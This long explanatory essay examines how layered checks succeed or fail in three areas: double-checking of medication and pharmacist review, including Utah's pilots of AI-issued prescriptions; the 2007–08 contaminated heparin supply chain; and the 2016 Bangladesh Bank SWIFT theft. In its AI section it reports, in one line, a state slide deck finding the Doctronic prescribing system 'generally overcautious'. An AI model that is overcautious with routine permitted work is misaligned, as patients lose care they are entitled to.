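Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, but the evidence for this practice is thin. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, where the rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. In 92.5% of those cases the check was primed, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second nurse's answer, for example by reading out the calculated dose and asking for confirmation. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check, in which the second nurse worked out the answer alone.

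When double-checking was compulsory, the study found no statistically significant reduction in errors after a double-check compared with an incomplete one or none. When it was optional, errors were less likely if nurses chose to double-check. This may be because nurses check more carefully when they choose to, or because careful nurses choose to check more often. The study included too few independent checks to test whether they work better.

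Double-checking looks more effective in trials. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with nurses in a simulated emergency. Double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, and of a wrong dose for the patient's weight from 9% to 33%, although the sample was too small to be sure about the second result. A nurse can easily compare a label with an order, but has to redo a calculation to find an error in it.

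The prescription always primes the pharmacist to some extent, because it states the drug and dose the doctor chose. The pharmacist can check more independently by working out the right dose from the patient's age and weight before reading the doctor's figure. In Xiamen, 115 of the 135 dosing errors were typing slips, such as a wrong unit. A pharmacist has a good chance of noticing those in a minute, but a plausible dose of the wrong drug is much harder to spot.

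### A check that the law requires

A US federal regulation requires doctors to prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, only for a legitimate medical purpose. It gives the pharmacist who fills the prescription a "corresponding responsibility", so the pharmacist cannot simply rely on the doctor. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an illegitimate prescription faces penalties, as does the doctor. In practice, regulators expect pharmacists to look into warning signs, such as many patients travelling long distances to one doctor and all receiving the same high dose.

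A pharmacist cannot escape liability by pointing to the doctor's signature. This discourages free riding, because the pharmacy has a reason to check even when it believes the doctor has done so. But a pharmacist who fears prosecution may turn away patients in real pain.

Employers also decide how much time pharmacists have to check prescriptions. In 2025 Walgreens, a large American pharmacy chain, agreed to pay up to $350 million to settle government claims that it had filled unlawful prescriptions. The US Department of Justice alleged that the company had pressed its pharmacists to fill prescriptions without taking the time to confirm they were valid. A law that requires a second firm to check prescriptions will achieve little if that firm can make the check a formality.

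The corresponding responsibility covers illegitimate prescriptions rather than honest mistakes, and it does not apply to naproxen or apixaban. A weaker duty applies to ordinary drugs. A 1990 federal law requires states to provide for a review of each prescription before a pharmacy fills it for a patient on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many states have extended this requirement to other patients.

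### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah's pilots remove part of the checking that happens before a prescription reaches the pharmacist. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, that lets the company's AI system renew existing prescriptions. The drugs must be on an approved list, which excludes controlled drugs and began with nearly 200 drugs, including naproxen and apixaban.

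The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the renewal process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system compares the photo with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It refers complicated cases to a physician. Under the original plan, a physician would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every renewal after it went to the pharmacy, and then 5–10% of renewals each month.

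Nolla Health's pilot, which began in autumn 2026, goes further by letting an AI issue first prescriptions. It covers creams and gels for adults with non-severe acne. The AI chooses from approved treatments based on the patient's answers and photographs of their face. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

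The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a stricter version. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI over hundreds of cases, and every case that the rules exclude must have been stopped. At the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The two accounts can hardly describe the same review schedule, and 100 patients would not normally supply hundreds of cases.

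In both versions, the second stage removes a check even though physicians still review every prescription, because a physician who reads a prescription the next day cannot stop it from reaching the pharmacy. A correction a day later is nearly as good as one beforehand for an acne cream that a patient will use for months, but it could come too late for a patient taking naproxen with apixaban.

The early stages are also too small to reveal rare errors. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one prescription per 1,000, twice the rate of severe errors that pharmacists intercepted in Xiamen. If each patient receives one prescription, there is a 90% chance of no such mistake among Nolla's first 100 patients, and a 55% chance of none among the first 600. Even if the AI made a mistake in one prescription per 100, there would be a 37% chance of none in the first stage. The pilot could therefore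 advance with a perfect record even if the AI were several times more dangerous than a doctor.

Utah has tightened Doctronic's first stage. The threshold of 250 now applies separately to each group of medicines, so easy renewals of allergy tablets no longer count towards the threshold for blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

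### Agreement with physicians as a test

The companies advance mainly by showing that physicians agree with the AI. Legion Health, which has a similar pilot for psychiatric refills, needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. By that figure, a clinician would have changed up to four in 100, though two dermatologists can reasonably choose different acne creams for the same patient.

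*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that Utah officials prepared for the state's medical licensing board, reports that physicians reviewing Doctronic's renewals agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that the system was generally overcautious. These results are encouraging, since a replacement for a physician does not need to be better than physicians.

But agreement is a weaker test if the reviewer sees the AI's answer first. Under Doctronic's plan, physicians review the AI's decisions and don't have to reach their own beforehand, so this looks like a primed check. The reviewer may also have only the information the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention apixaban and the network has no record of it, the physician and the AI will probably both approve the naproxen, and the case will count as agreement.

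Access to the patient's full medical record would make that less likely. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require this access for Doctronic's renewals, and the slides list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board objected that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained in May that human review would become intermittent instead of continuous.

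The board's concern about assessment is reasonable, but the AI should be compared with current practice. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the AI's questions may be more thorough in those cases. Limiting the number of renewals before a visit to a clinician also reduces the danger. The department's reply is weaker because it defends only the first stage, while the board was objecting to a plan that would end that stage. The state's early safety record has the same problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, records no serious incidents, but a physician had authorised every prescription it covered.

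### What the pharmacist is told

Once physicians no longer approve prescriptions in advance, the pharmacist is the last professional who can stop one, and may be the only person to look at it before the patient does. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to identify AI renewals clearly to pharmacists, and describes the label as an extra layer of clinical oversight. A pharmacist with a concern can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician through a direct line.

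However, every prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician. In the first stage, that physician or a colleague has read the prescription. In the second stage, the name may mean only that a physician approved the rules the AI follows. The agreement does not require the label to show which is the case, so a pharmacist could easily believe that a doctor has examined a renewal that no human has seen. The airports that handled the Lockerbie bag made a similar assumption.

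The named physician also faces less risk than usual. Under the Doctronic agreement, Utah will not discipline a physician for relying on the AI if the physician is only the named prescriber for the renewal and does not deal directly with the patient or another health worker. This is hard to reconcile with the state's assurance, in its published answers, that licensing standards for the responsible professionals have not changed. Patients can still sue, and the companies must carry malpractice insurance or cover the risk themselves, so the companies bear some of the cost of mistakes.

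A better label would state whether a physician had read that particular prescription and which records the AI had used. If those records did not include the patient's kidney tests, the pharmacist would know to ask about them. The state says it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. That is considerate to busy pharmacists, but their work has become more important, and some may need to do it differently.

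### If pharmacies automate their own review

Pharmacies have the same reason as clinics to save professional time. A chain could let software approve routine renewals and send only the exceptions to a pharmacist. The software might even catch more drug interactions than pharmacists do, given how many the Chicago pharmacies missed. But if it used the same incomplete medication history or the same underlying model as the prescribing AI, both could miss the same error, and no person would have read the prescription.

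The prescribing company would have difficulty noticing such a change because its work comes before the pharmacist's. Its renewals would go out as before, and pharmacies are not parties to the state's agreements with Doctronic and Nolla. State auditors check the companies' figures but not how carefully pharmacists read prescriptions.

Starting in the second stage, Doctronic has to report how often pharmacists refer renewals back to it. Suppose they question 0.5% of 1,000 renewals a month, or five on average. If every pharmacy stopped checking, the company would probably notice the missing referrals within a month or two. If only one chain, handling a fifth of the renewals, stopped checking, the average would fall from five to four, which is well within normal variation. A company that noticed a drop would also be tempted to take the drop as evidence that its AI was improving.

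Utah could test whether pharmacists catch prescribing errors, as the Chicago reporters did. It could send pharmacies a few renewals with planted errors, such as naproxen for a test patient already on apixaban, and count how many the pharmacists queried before handing over the drug. Before allowing physicians to review fewer prescriptions, the state could repeat the test every few months to see whether pharmacists were catching fewer errors.

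## Pharmaceuticals: the contaminated heparin of 2007 and 2008

A pharmacist can question a prescription but cannot tell by looking whether a vial contains what its label says. In late 2007 and early 2008, patients across the United States had severe reactions to heparin, a common blood thinner, because somebody had mixed a cheap imitation into the raw material. The drug had passed laboratory tests at more than one company. Hospital and dialysis staff were the ones who noticed something was wrong, although they had no test for the imitation.

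### From pig intestines to dialysis clinics

Heparin stops blood from clotting. Surgeons use it in heart operations, and dialysis clinics use it to keep patients' blood flowing through the machine. Manufacturers extract it from the lining of pig intestines. It is a mixture of similar sugar chains of different sizes, so its purity is harder to check than a simple chemical's.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the case in *Food and Drug Administration* (2010). The supply chain it describes starts in small workshops in Chinese villages, which turn pig intestines into crude heparin. Consolidators buy crude heparin from many workshops and blend it into larger lots, which other firms refine into the active ingredient. The refiner in this case was Changzhou SPL, a Chinese plant majority-owned by Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL)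 of Wisconsin. Baxter, an American healthcare company, put the ingredient into vials and sold them to hospitals and dialysis centres. It supplied about half of the heparin in the United States.

SPL's chief executive, David Strunce, told Congress in *Statement of David G. Strunce* (2008) that the company had gone to China because North America did not have enough pigs, not simply to save money. Chinese crude heparin, he said, had at times cost more than North American material. But buying from so many small workshops meant that one dishonest workshop could spoil a whole blended lot, and it was hard to trace which one had done it.

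### An imitation that passed the test

The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, or OSCS. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a cheap arthritis supplement made from animal cartilage. Adding extra sulfate groups to it produces a substance that slows clotting, as heparin does. An FDA official quoted in the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) put the cost of making OSCS at about $20 a kilogram, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin.

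FDA investigators believe that makers of crude heparin in China added the contaminant, but nobody has identified them. Chinese officials denied that the contamination happened in China and refused to let the FDA conduct a criminal investigation there.

The standard tests came from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets American drug standards. They relied heavily on potency, meaning how strongly a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the potency test was based on the assumption that diluted heparin would be weaker. This is true of heparin diluted with an inert powder, but OSCS also slows clotting, so a lot that contained it could still pass.

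Refining did not remove the OSCS either. Baxter's chief executive, Robert Parkinson, told Congress that refiners add alcohol to a solution of crude heparin so that the most highly charged molecules settle out (*Heparin contamination was deliberate*, 2008). Those molecules are normally heparin, but OSCS carries even more charge, so the refiners collected it too.

Two other techniques eventually detected the contaminant. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and records signals from its atoms, so an unexpected substance can show up as extra signals. Capillary electrophoresis uses an electric field to separate molecules in a thin tube. The FDA published methods using both on 6 March 2008 and identified the contaminant as OSCS on 17 March.

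### What the companies checked

It is hard to know what the workshops and consolidators checked for themselves. One consolidator refused to let visiting FDA inspectors see its records or walk through its laboratory. SPL had audited its consolidators for more than a decade, and before approving one it made trial batches from samples of that consolidator's crude heparin. From 2006 Changzhou SPL also audited the workshops. SPL told Baxter that the workshops collected veterinary records to show that the pigs were free of disease, but such records could not show whether anyone later added something to the heparin.

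Changzhou SPL tested the crude heparin on arrival and the refined ingredient before shipping it. But FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) found that the plant had set no limits for impurities and did not test for them adequately. The plant had also used crude heparin from a workshop it had judged unacceptable, and had shipped the resulting ingredient to the United States. According to the FDA's inspection findings (2008), one supplier had no records before March 2006 showing where its crude heparin came from. The plant had also closed investigations into failed lots without finding a cause.

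Strunce insisted that these faults had nothing to do with the contamination, because no test then required could detect OSCS. He may be right, since nobody has shown that the rejected workshop supplied OSCS. But a plant that uses material from a supplier it has rejected has poor control over what goes into its product. Techpool, the plant's Chinese part-owner, was a consolidator with a site next door, so Changzhou SPL may also have been checking crude heparin supplied by one of its owners.

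Baxter at first relied on a December 2002 audit by Wyeth, which then owned the heparin business. It did not conduct its own audit of the plant until September 2007. Parkinson accepted that Baxter should have done so before it began buying in 2004, but doubted that an audit would have found OSCS. Baxter tested every lot, although the rules allowed it to test only a sample, and its tests went beyond the USP standard.

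Baxter's auditors were satisfied with a plant in which the FDA found serious faults five months later. The House staff concluded that either the auditors were less than competent or the plant had deteriorated very quickly. Another possible explanation is that the FDA's inspectors looked harder because they knew patients had been hurt.

### The inspection that the FDA missed

Baxter asked the FDA in February 2004 for permission to use the Changzhou ingredient. An FDA chemist requested an inspection but picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" instead of Changzhou SPL from a computer menu. The chemist had entered the correct identification numbers, but the software did not compare them with the name. The FDA had inspected the other plant in 2002, when that plant was making a diuretic and an antibiotic, so an official decided no new inspection was necessary. The FDA approved Baxter's request in June.

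SPL assumed from this approval that the FDA was satisfied with the plant's quality systems. Baxter told Congress that it did not depend on FDA inspections, though it had recorded that the FDA had never visited the plant. The Chinese authorities had listed the plant as a chemical factory instead of a licensed drug maker, so China's drug regulator was apparently not watching it either.

Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, testified to Congress that an inspection in 2004 would probably not have prevented the contamination. It seems to have begun long afterwards, and the FDA had traced it to 12 Chinese companies. The House staff agreed that inspectors could not have found OSCS in 2004, but said they might have found enough other faults to keep the plant out of the American market. In that case Baxter would probably have kept buying from SPL's plant in Wisconsin, which also used Chinese crude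 heparin, some of which contained OSCS.

Woodcock's argument is convincing for 2004 but not for the years that followed. Companies that later tested their stored samples found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006. According to GAO, the FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms between that month and December 2007. An inspection in 2007 might at least have discovered the material from the rejected workshop, as the February 2008 inspection did.

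### How clinicians raised the alarm

On 19 November 2007, children on dialysis at a Missouri hospital began having allergic-type reactions. Within minutes of starting treatment, patients had swollen faces, racing hearts and low blood pressure. Someone at the hospital reported the reactions to the state health department, which told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 7 January 2008. The CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008) counts eight episodes in four patients by mid-January.

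The CDC used email lists and public health notices to ask kidney specialists across the country whether they had seen anything similar. Two days later, a dialysis supply company replied that it had heard of about 50 such reactions in six states over the previous two weeks. A second supply company had heard of some by 10 December. Baxter normally received about 30 adverse event reports a year for its heparin vials and had noticed an increase around the new year. Each company had part of the evidence, but the national pattern became clear only when the CDC asked.

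If the second supply company had alerted the CDC in December, the investigation could have begun about four weeks earlier. The FDA's database contains 182 reports of adverse events in heparin patients for December 2007, compared with 44 for October, though some are duplicates.

Investigators first suspected the dialysis equipment. But the patients had used filters from four manufacturers, and in 61 of the first 65 cases they had received Baxter's heparin. The CDC then compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 used Baxter's heparin, but only one of the other 23 did. By the end of January, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, investigators had identified 152 reactions in 113 patients in 13 states.

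Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January, but four days later a patient reacted to heparin from one of those lots. Baxter then wanted to recall nearly all its heparin. The FDA feared a shortage and had the company wait until APP Pharmaceuticals, the other large supplier, could cover the market. In the meantime, the FDA advised clinicians who had no alternative to use the lowest necessary dose and give it slowly. The wider recall began at the end of February.

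The clinicians in Missouri did well, but final users are not a dependable check. Contaminated heparin had entered the world's supply about 18 months before the first known cluster. By March 2008 at least ten countries had found OSCS in their heparin, yet only the United States and Germany had seen a rise in reactions. One possible reason is that American doctors tended to give heparin as a rapid injection, which makes a sudden fall in blood pressure more dangerous. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* reports that a Brazilian hospital used NMR to find OSCS in its own stock, although none of its patients had reacted.

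Even when patients react, staff may not suspect the drug. *Finding Potential Adverse Events in the Unstructured Text* describes hospital records of patients whose blood pressure fell suddenly after they received heparin, where neither nurses nor doctors linked the fall to the drug. The increase in these episodes began before 2006, so OSCS probably does not explain all of them.

### How many people died

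In April 2008, House staff gave a figure of at least 81 deaths. By 2016, members of the House were citing 149, according to Brennan's *Congressmen Slam FDA's Handling of Investigation Into Tainted Chinese Heparin* (2016). *Heparin Mimetics* gives 246, but that is the number of recorded deaths among patients receiving heparin in the period, many of whom were already very ill.

The FDA examined 94 reports of deaths that it received in the first three months of 2008. It judged that heparin had probably caused three of the deaths, but it did not know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the reports gave a lot number. The FDA could establish whether the heparin was contaminated in 12 cases, and it was contaminated in five of them. The FDA could not show that contaminated heparin had caused any of those five deaths.

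The monthly totals still suggest a large effect. From January to October 2007, the FDA's database shows an average of 11 deaths a month among patients given heparin. From November to March it shows 197 in total, about 140 more than expected at that rate. This estimate is rough. The totals include duplicates, and publicity probably encouraged reporting, but doctors and hospitals did not have to report deaths, so some will be missing from the database. Both 81 and 149 are plausible figures, but neither is a count of proven cases.

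### Missing checks and a shared blind spot

Some of the checks in this chain were missing. The FDA did not inspect the plant, Baxter did not audit it before buying its heparin, and one supplier had no records of where its crude heparin came from. An investigator can find gaps like these by comparing what each party should have done with what it did.

The companies did run the laboratory tests, record the results and ship only lots that passed, but the tests could not distinguish the contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, from heparin. Counting the tests would therefore have overstated how well the supply chain was protected.

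Suppose that 100 lots are bad, 80 with ordinary faults such as low potency and 20 with OSCS. The standard test misses 5% of the ordinary faults and all of the OSCS. After two companies have each run the test independently, an average of 0.2 lots with ordinary faults remain undetected, along with all 20 lots with OSCS. If a third company runs the same test, it catches another 0.19 lots on average. If it instead runs a test that detects only OSCS, with a 5% miss rate, it catches an average of 19 lots, a hundred times as many. Baxter's decision to test every lot was conscientious, but it didn't help against OSCS because the test could not detect it.

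Valsartan also passed tests that could not detect its contaminant, but that contamination was an accident. Whoever added OSCS probably knew that it would pass the tests. GAO cites researchers who believe that the chemical was chosen deliberately by someone who knew how it affects clotting. A cheat can learn from a published standard what to imitate, and if every buyer uses the same standard, there is only one test to beat. AOG's customers were vulnerable in the same way because they all relied on one kind of certificate.

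The companies could probably have found a different test earlier. Strunce said that nobody in the industry used the two methods the FDA later recommended. But once patients had been hurt, the FDA found a way to tell good lots from bad in less than two months. Before that, the USP had assured the companies that their tests were sufficient, and they had little reason to pay for another.

### What has changed since 2008

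Testing has improved most. Since October 2009, the USP standard has required NMR and chromatography, a way of separating mixtures, both to confirm that a sample is heparin and to rule out OSCS. These tests should catch the original fraud, and NMR may also reveal substances that nobody was looking for. But *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* found that the contaminants varied in structure and that somebody had added them at the first stages of production, which is a good reason to test crude heparin as well as the refined ingredient.

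A better test does not help if a company ignores the result. BioWorld's *Warning letter shows vulnerabilities of crude heparin used in API* describes a Chinese manufacturer that kept testing its crude heparin for material from cows and other ruminants until it passed. Results for one batch ranged from a failing 343 parts per million to an acceptable 2.3. If a test misses a bad batch 20% of the time, a company that allows itself five attempts will pass that batch 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Extra tests let fewer bad batches through only if a single failure stops the batch.

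The FDA also began inspecting Chinese heparin firms, visiting 11 of them between January 2008 and January 2010. When two consolidators refused full access, it recorded that no action was needed, although both had shipped crude heparin directly to the United States in 2006. In 2012 Congress passed a law that treats a factory's drugs as adulterated if the factory refuses an inspection. But Gaffney (2014), in *Chinese Company Used Suppliers Linked to Contaminated Heparin Scandal, FDA Claims*, reports that another heparin maker still kept inspectors out that year. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

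Crude heparin is still hard to trace back to its source. RAPS (2020), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA had warned a Chinese maker of crude heparin that its poor quality system cast doubt on the traceability of its drugs. A 2013 American law requires companies to trace prescription medicines electronically, and the FDA phased in the main requirements for larger companies during 2025. This should make it easier to find and remove recalled vials. However, the law covers only finished packages from the manufacturer onwards, not raw ingredients, so a hospital can trace a vial of heparin to the company that filled it but not to the workshops that processed the intestines.

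## Finance: the Bangladesh Bank theft and the banks that questioned the payments

A bank payment can pass through four organisations in a day, while a bad lot of heparin can sit in a storeroom for months before a nurse opens it. In February 2016 hackers used stolen credentials to order transfers of $951 million from an account that Bangladesh's central bank holds in New York. They got $81 million. A Sri Lankan bank held up another $20 million because the sum looked too large. The remaining $850 million never left New York, largely because of a sanctions check that was not designed to detect theft.

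### How a central bank pays in dollars

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, has kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York since 1972. The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, provides accounts for about 250 foreign central banks and other official institutions.

Suppose Bangladesh Bank wants to pay an engineering firm in Colombo. An operator in Dhaka sends the New York Fed an order over SWIFT, a messaging network used by more than 11,000 financial institutions. SWIFT confirms which bank's system sent the order but does not move the money. The New York Fed takes the dollars out of Bangladesh Bank's account and sends them to a routing bank, also called a correspondent bank. This is a commercial bank where the firm's bank in Colombo keeps a dollar account. The routing bank credits the firm's bank, which credits the firm. Any of the paying, routing and receiving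 banks can hold a payment it doubts. The New York Fed also notifies Bangladesh Bank of each payment, so that Bangladesh Bank can spot any it did not order.

In a letter to Congresswoman Carolyn Maloney, quoted in The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*, the New York Fed described how it checks payment orders. Programs check each order's format and screen it for possible breaches of US sanctions, and employees look only at orders that fail. The Fed wrote that these steps "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer". Das and Spicer reported in their 2016 Reuters examination of the theft that about ten people processed these orders at the Fed, which handled about $800 billion of payments a day.

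### Some three dozen orders

American prosecutors blame North Korean hackers for the theft, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. Bangladesh Bank sued the Philippine bank that received most of the money, and a ruling in that case, Supreme Court, New York County's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2022), gives Bangladesh Bank's version of events. The hackers began emailing malicious links to Bangladesh Bank's staff in January 2015, and a year later they could log in to its SWIFT system.

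The hackers began sending payment orders on Thursday 4 February 2016, when most of the staff in Dhaka had gone home for the weekend. The first order, for $20 million to Sri Lanka, reached New York just after 9.55 am. Dozens more followed, nearly all without the name of a routing bank, so the New York Fed rejected them. The hackers learned from the rejection messages what was wrong, added the missing details and sent the orders again.

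Sources disagree on how many payment orders the hackers sent. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that the Fed rejected all 35 orders, then paid five of them on the second attempt. According to Bangladesh Bank, the hackers sent 36 orders, and the Fed paid the Sri Lankan one immediately and later paid four of the 34 that the hackers sent again. In both accounts, the Fed paid five orders and held 30.

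| Orders | Check | Result | Person or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, for $951 million | SWIFT's authentication | Passed, because the credentials were valid | Program |
| All, at the first attempt | New York Fed's format check | Rejected, except perhaps the Sri Lankan order | Program |
| Five, for $101 million | New York Fed's format and sanctions checks | Paid | Program |
| Thirty, for $850 million | New York Fed's sanctions check | Held | Program flagged several, then staff examined them |
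| One to Sri Lanka, for $20 million | Deutsche Bank, routing bank | Forwarded, then queried | Query probably by a person |
| The same order | Pan Asia Bank, receiving bank | Credited but not released | Person |
| Four to the Philippines, for $81 million | Wells Fargo, BNY Mellon and Citibank, routing banks | Forwarded | Not known |
| The same four orders | Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), receiving bank | Held for 45 minutes, then released | People |

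### "Fandation"

The $20 million was for the Shalika Foundation, which had an account at a Colombo branch of Pan Asia Bank. In the best-known version of the story, a spelling mistake exposed the theft. Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016) cites Bangladesh Bank officials as saying that the hackers wrote "fandation" for "foundation", and that Deutsche Bank noticed and asked Bangladesh Bank to explain. Deutsche Bank declined to comment.

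Sri Lankan evidence suggests that Pan Asia deserves more of the credit. The Daily Star's *$20m she expected, but not from Dhaka* describes a police report on the case and gives the misspelling as "Fundation". Pan Asia credited the money on 4 February but refused to release it because the amount was unusually large, and asked for further verification. The foundation's head had told the bank to expect $20 million from a Japanese fund, so the sender was also not the one it expected. (She says that an acquaintance arranged the payment and that she did not know the money was stolen.) According to The Daily Star's *BB honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016’s reserve heist*, Pan Asia noticed the payment first and referred it to Deutsche Bank. Daily FT's *Bangladesh central bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (2025) reports that Bangladesh Bank held a ceremony in July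 2025 to thank Pan Asia's staff, so it seems to accept this account.

These accounts are consistent if Pan Asia asked Deutsche Bank about the amount, and Deutsche Bank then noticed the misspelling and asked Dhaka. Deutsche Bank must already have forwarded the money, or Pan Asia could not have credited it, so the misspelling apparently did not stop the payment when it first went through Deutsche Bank. That would make the misspelling less important than the size of the payment, and Pan Asia would probably have held a correctly spelled order too.

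Pan Asia caught the payment more through skill than luck, because someone there knew what a normal deposit looked like and was willing to keep a customer waiting. An almost identical sum, $19,999,990, arrived in one of the Philippine accounts, and the thieves got nearly all of it.

### "Jupiter"

The hackers had addressed the Philippine payments to RCBC's branch on Jupiter Street in Manila. "Jupiter" was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. Neither was connected to the theft. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the theft told Das and Spicer that the catch was a "total fluke".

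The match was luck, but the staff then used their own judgment. According to the Fed's letter, the screening program flagged several orders from a batch of 30 on Thursday afternoon. An employee whose job was to check for sanctions breaches could have seen that the program had confused a street in Manila with an Iranian tanker, and released the orders. Instead, staff looked at the flagged orders together and judged the activity suspicious. That evening they asked Dhaka about 12 of the orders, pointing out that the payees were individuals. The pharmacy technician who saw red spots on tablets while counting them also noticed a problem beyond the assigned task.

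It is less certain that "Jupiter" set off the program. Das and Spicer report that the word was discovered on Friday, during a fuller review, when the Fed was already holding the orders. They also report that the four Philippine orders the Fed had paid contained the same word. If the program flagged every "Jupiter", it should have stopped those too. Dhaka Tribune quotes Maloney as saying that the word appeared in "one of the orders". American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* reports that a Bangladesh Bank document gives a different reason, that the 30 orders lacked details about the payees.

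The Fed's letter is good evidence that a sanctions alert came first. The claim that "Jupiter" caused the alert depends on Maloney and unnamed sources, and nobody has publicly explained why four orders with the same address got through. On any of these accounts, the check happened by accident. Without an alert, the 30 corrected orders would probably have gone through automatically like the other five, and the Fed would first have had a chance to notice when it reviewed the payments the next day.

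### How the $81 million got away

According to Fortune (2016), Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, said that its staff had "acted properly" because the hackers had valid credentials. But valid credentials show only that an order came through Bangladesh Bank's system, not that an authorized person gave it. AOG's customers relied on certificates in much the same way.

The orders were also unusual in their number and recipients. Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment orders in the eight months to January 2016, or about 36 a month, so the hackers sent roughly a month's worth in a few hours. A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Das and Spicer that none of the 285 was to an individual. If that is right, a rule to hold all payments from this account to individuals would have stopped the whole $81 million without delaying any genuine payment in those eight months. The Fed usually looked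 for unusual patterns the day after, whereas card companies look for them in real time.

The paid orders also named some of the same payees as the orders that the Fed had held. Comparing the two sets on Thursday evening could have revealed the connection. On Friday the Fed queried the four Philippine payments, but it sent its questions to Dhaka over SWIFT, and the hackers controlled the system at Bangladesh Bank. Their malware had also disabled the printer that produced the bank's payment notices. The orders, the notices and the queries all depended on one compromised system, so this was a common-cause failure. A telephone call to a number already on file would have been a more independent check.

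Weekends made the problem worse. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, New York's is Saturday and Sunday, and the Philippines had a holiday on the Monday. On Friday morning the official on duty in Dhaka found no printed messages, assumed the printer had broken again and left at about 11.15. His colleagues printed the messages on Saturday at about 12.30 pm and saw what had happened. They emailed an address from the Fed's website three times, telephoned and sent a fax, but the Fed monitored those contacts only on weekdays. They got a SWIFT message through at about 1 am on Monday, New York time. On Monday evening the Fed told them it had alerted the routing banks.

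Most of the money was still at RCBC for almost all of that time. Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC's Jupiter Street branch had used fake driving licences to open accounts in May 2015 for people who did not exist, and ignored it when four of its five letters to them came back undelivered. On Friday 5 February, about $22.7 million left one of the accounts. RCBC froze the accounts that evening, but a senior manager had the freeze lifted after 45 minutes. According to *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2023), somebody allegedly signed RCBC out of SWIFT on Sunday, so it did not receive Monday's requests to stop the payments until 9.11 on Tuesday morning. The branch then allegedly moved $58.2 million out of the accounts before RCBC froze what was left at 3.31 pm.

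RCBC denies being part of any conspiracy and describes the opening of the accounts as a lapse in its procedures. If these figures are right, 72% of the money was still in the original accounts on Tuesday morning, and a freeze that lasted the weekend would have saved it. Bangladesh Bank's lawyer argued that the Fed should at least have asked the receiving banks to hold the payments once it had doubts. That criticism seems fair, because a request on Friday would have taken little effort, although it might have achieved nothing if people inside RCBC were helping the thieves.

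### What each bank stood to lose

Free riding cannot fully explain Bangladesh Bank's poor defences, because the bank had by far the most at stake and the money at risk was its own. A police forensic expert told Das and Spicer that the bank had no firewall and connected its SWIFT computers with $10 second-hand switches. According to Fortune (2016), the head of the Bangladeshi inquiry said SWIFT had left out 13 security measures when it connected a new payment system there. SWIFT denied responsibility and told its members they had to secure their own computers.

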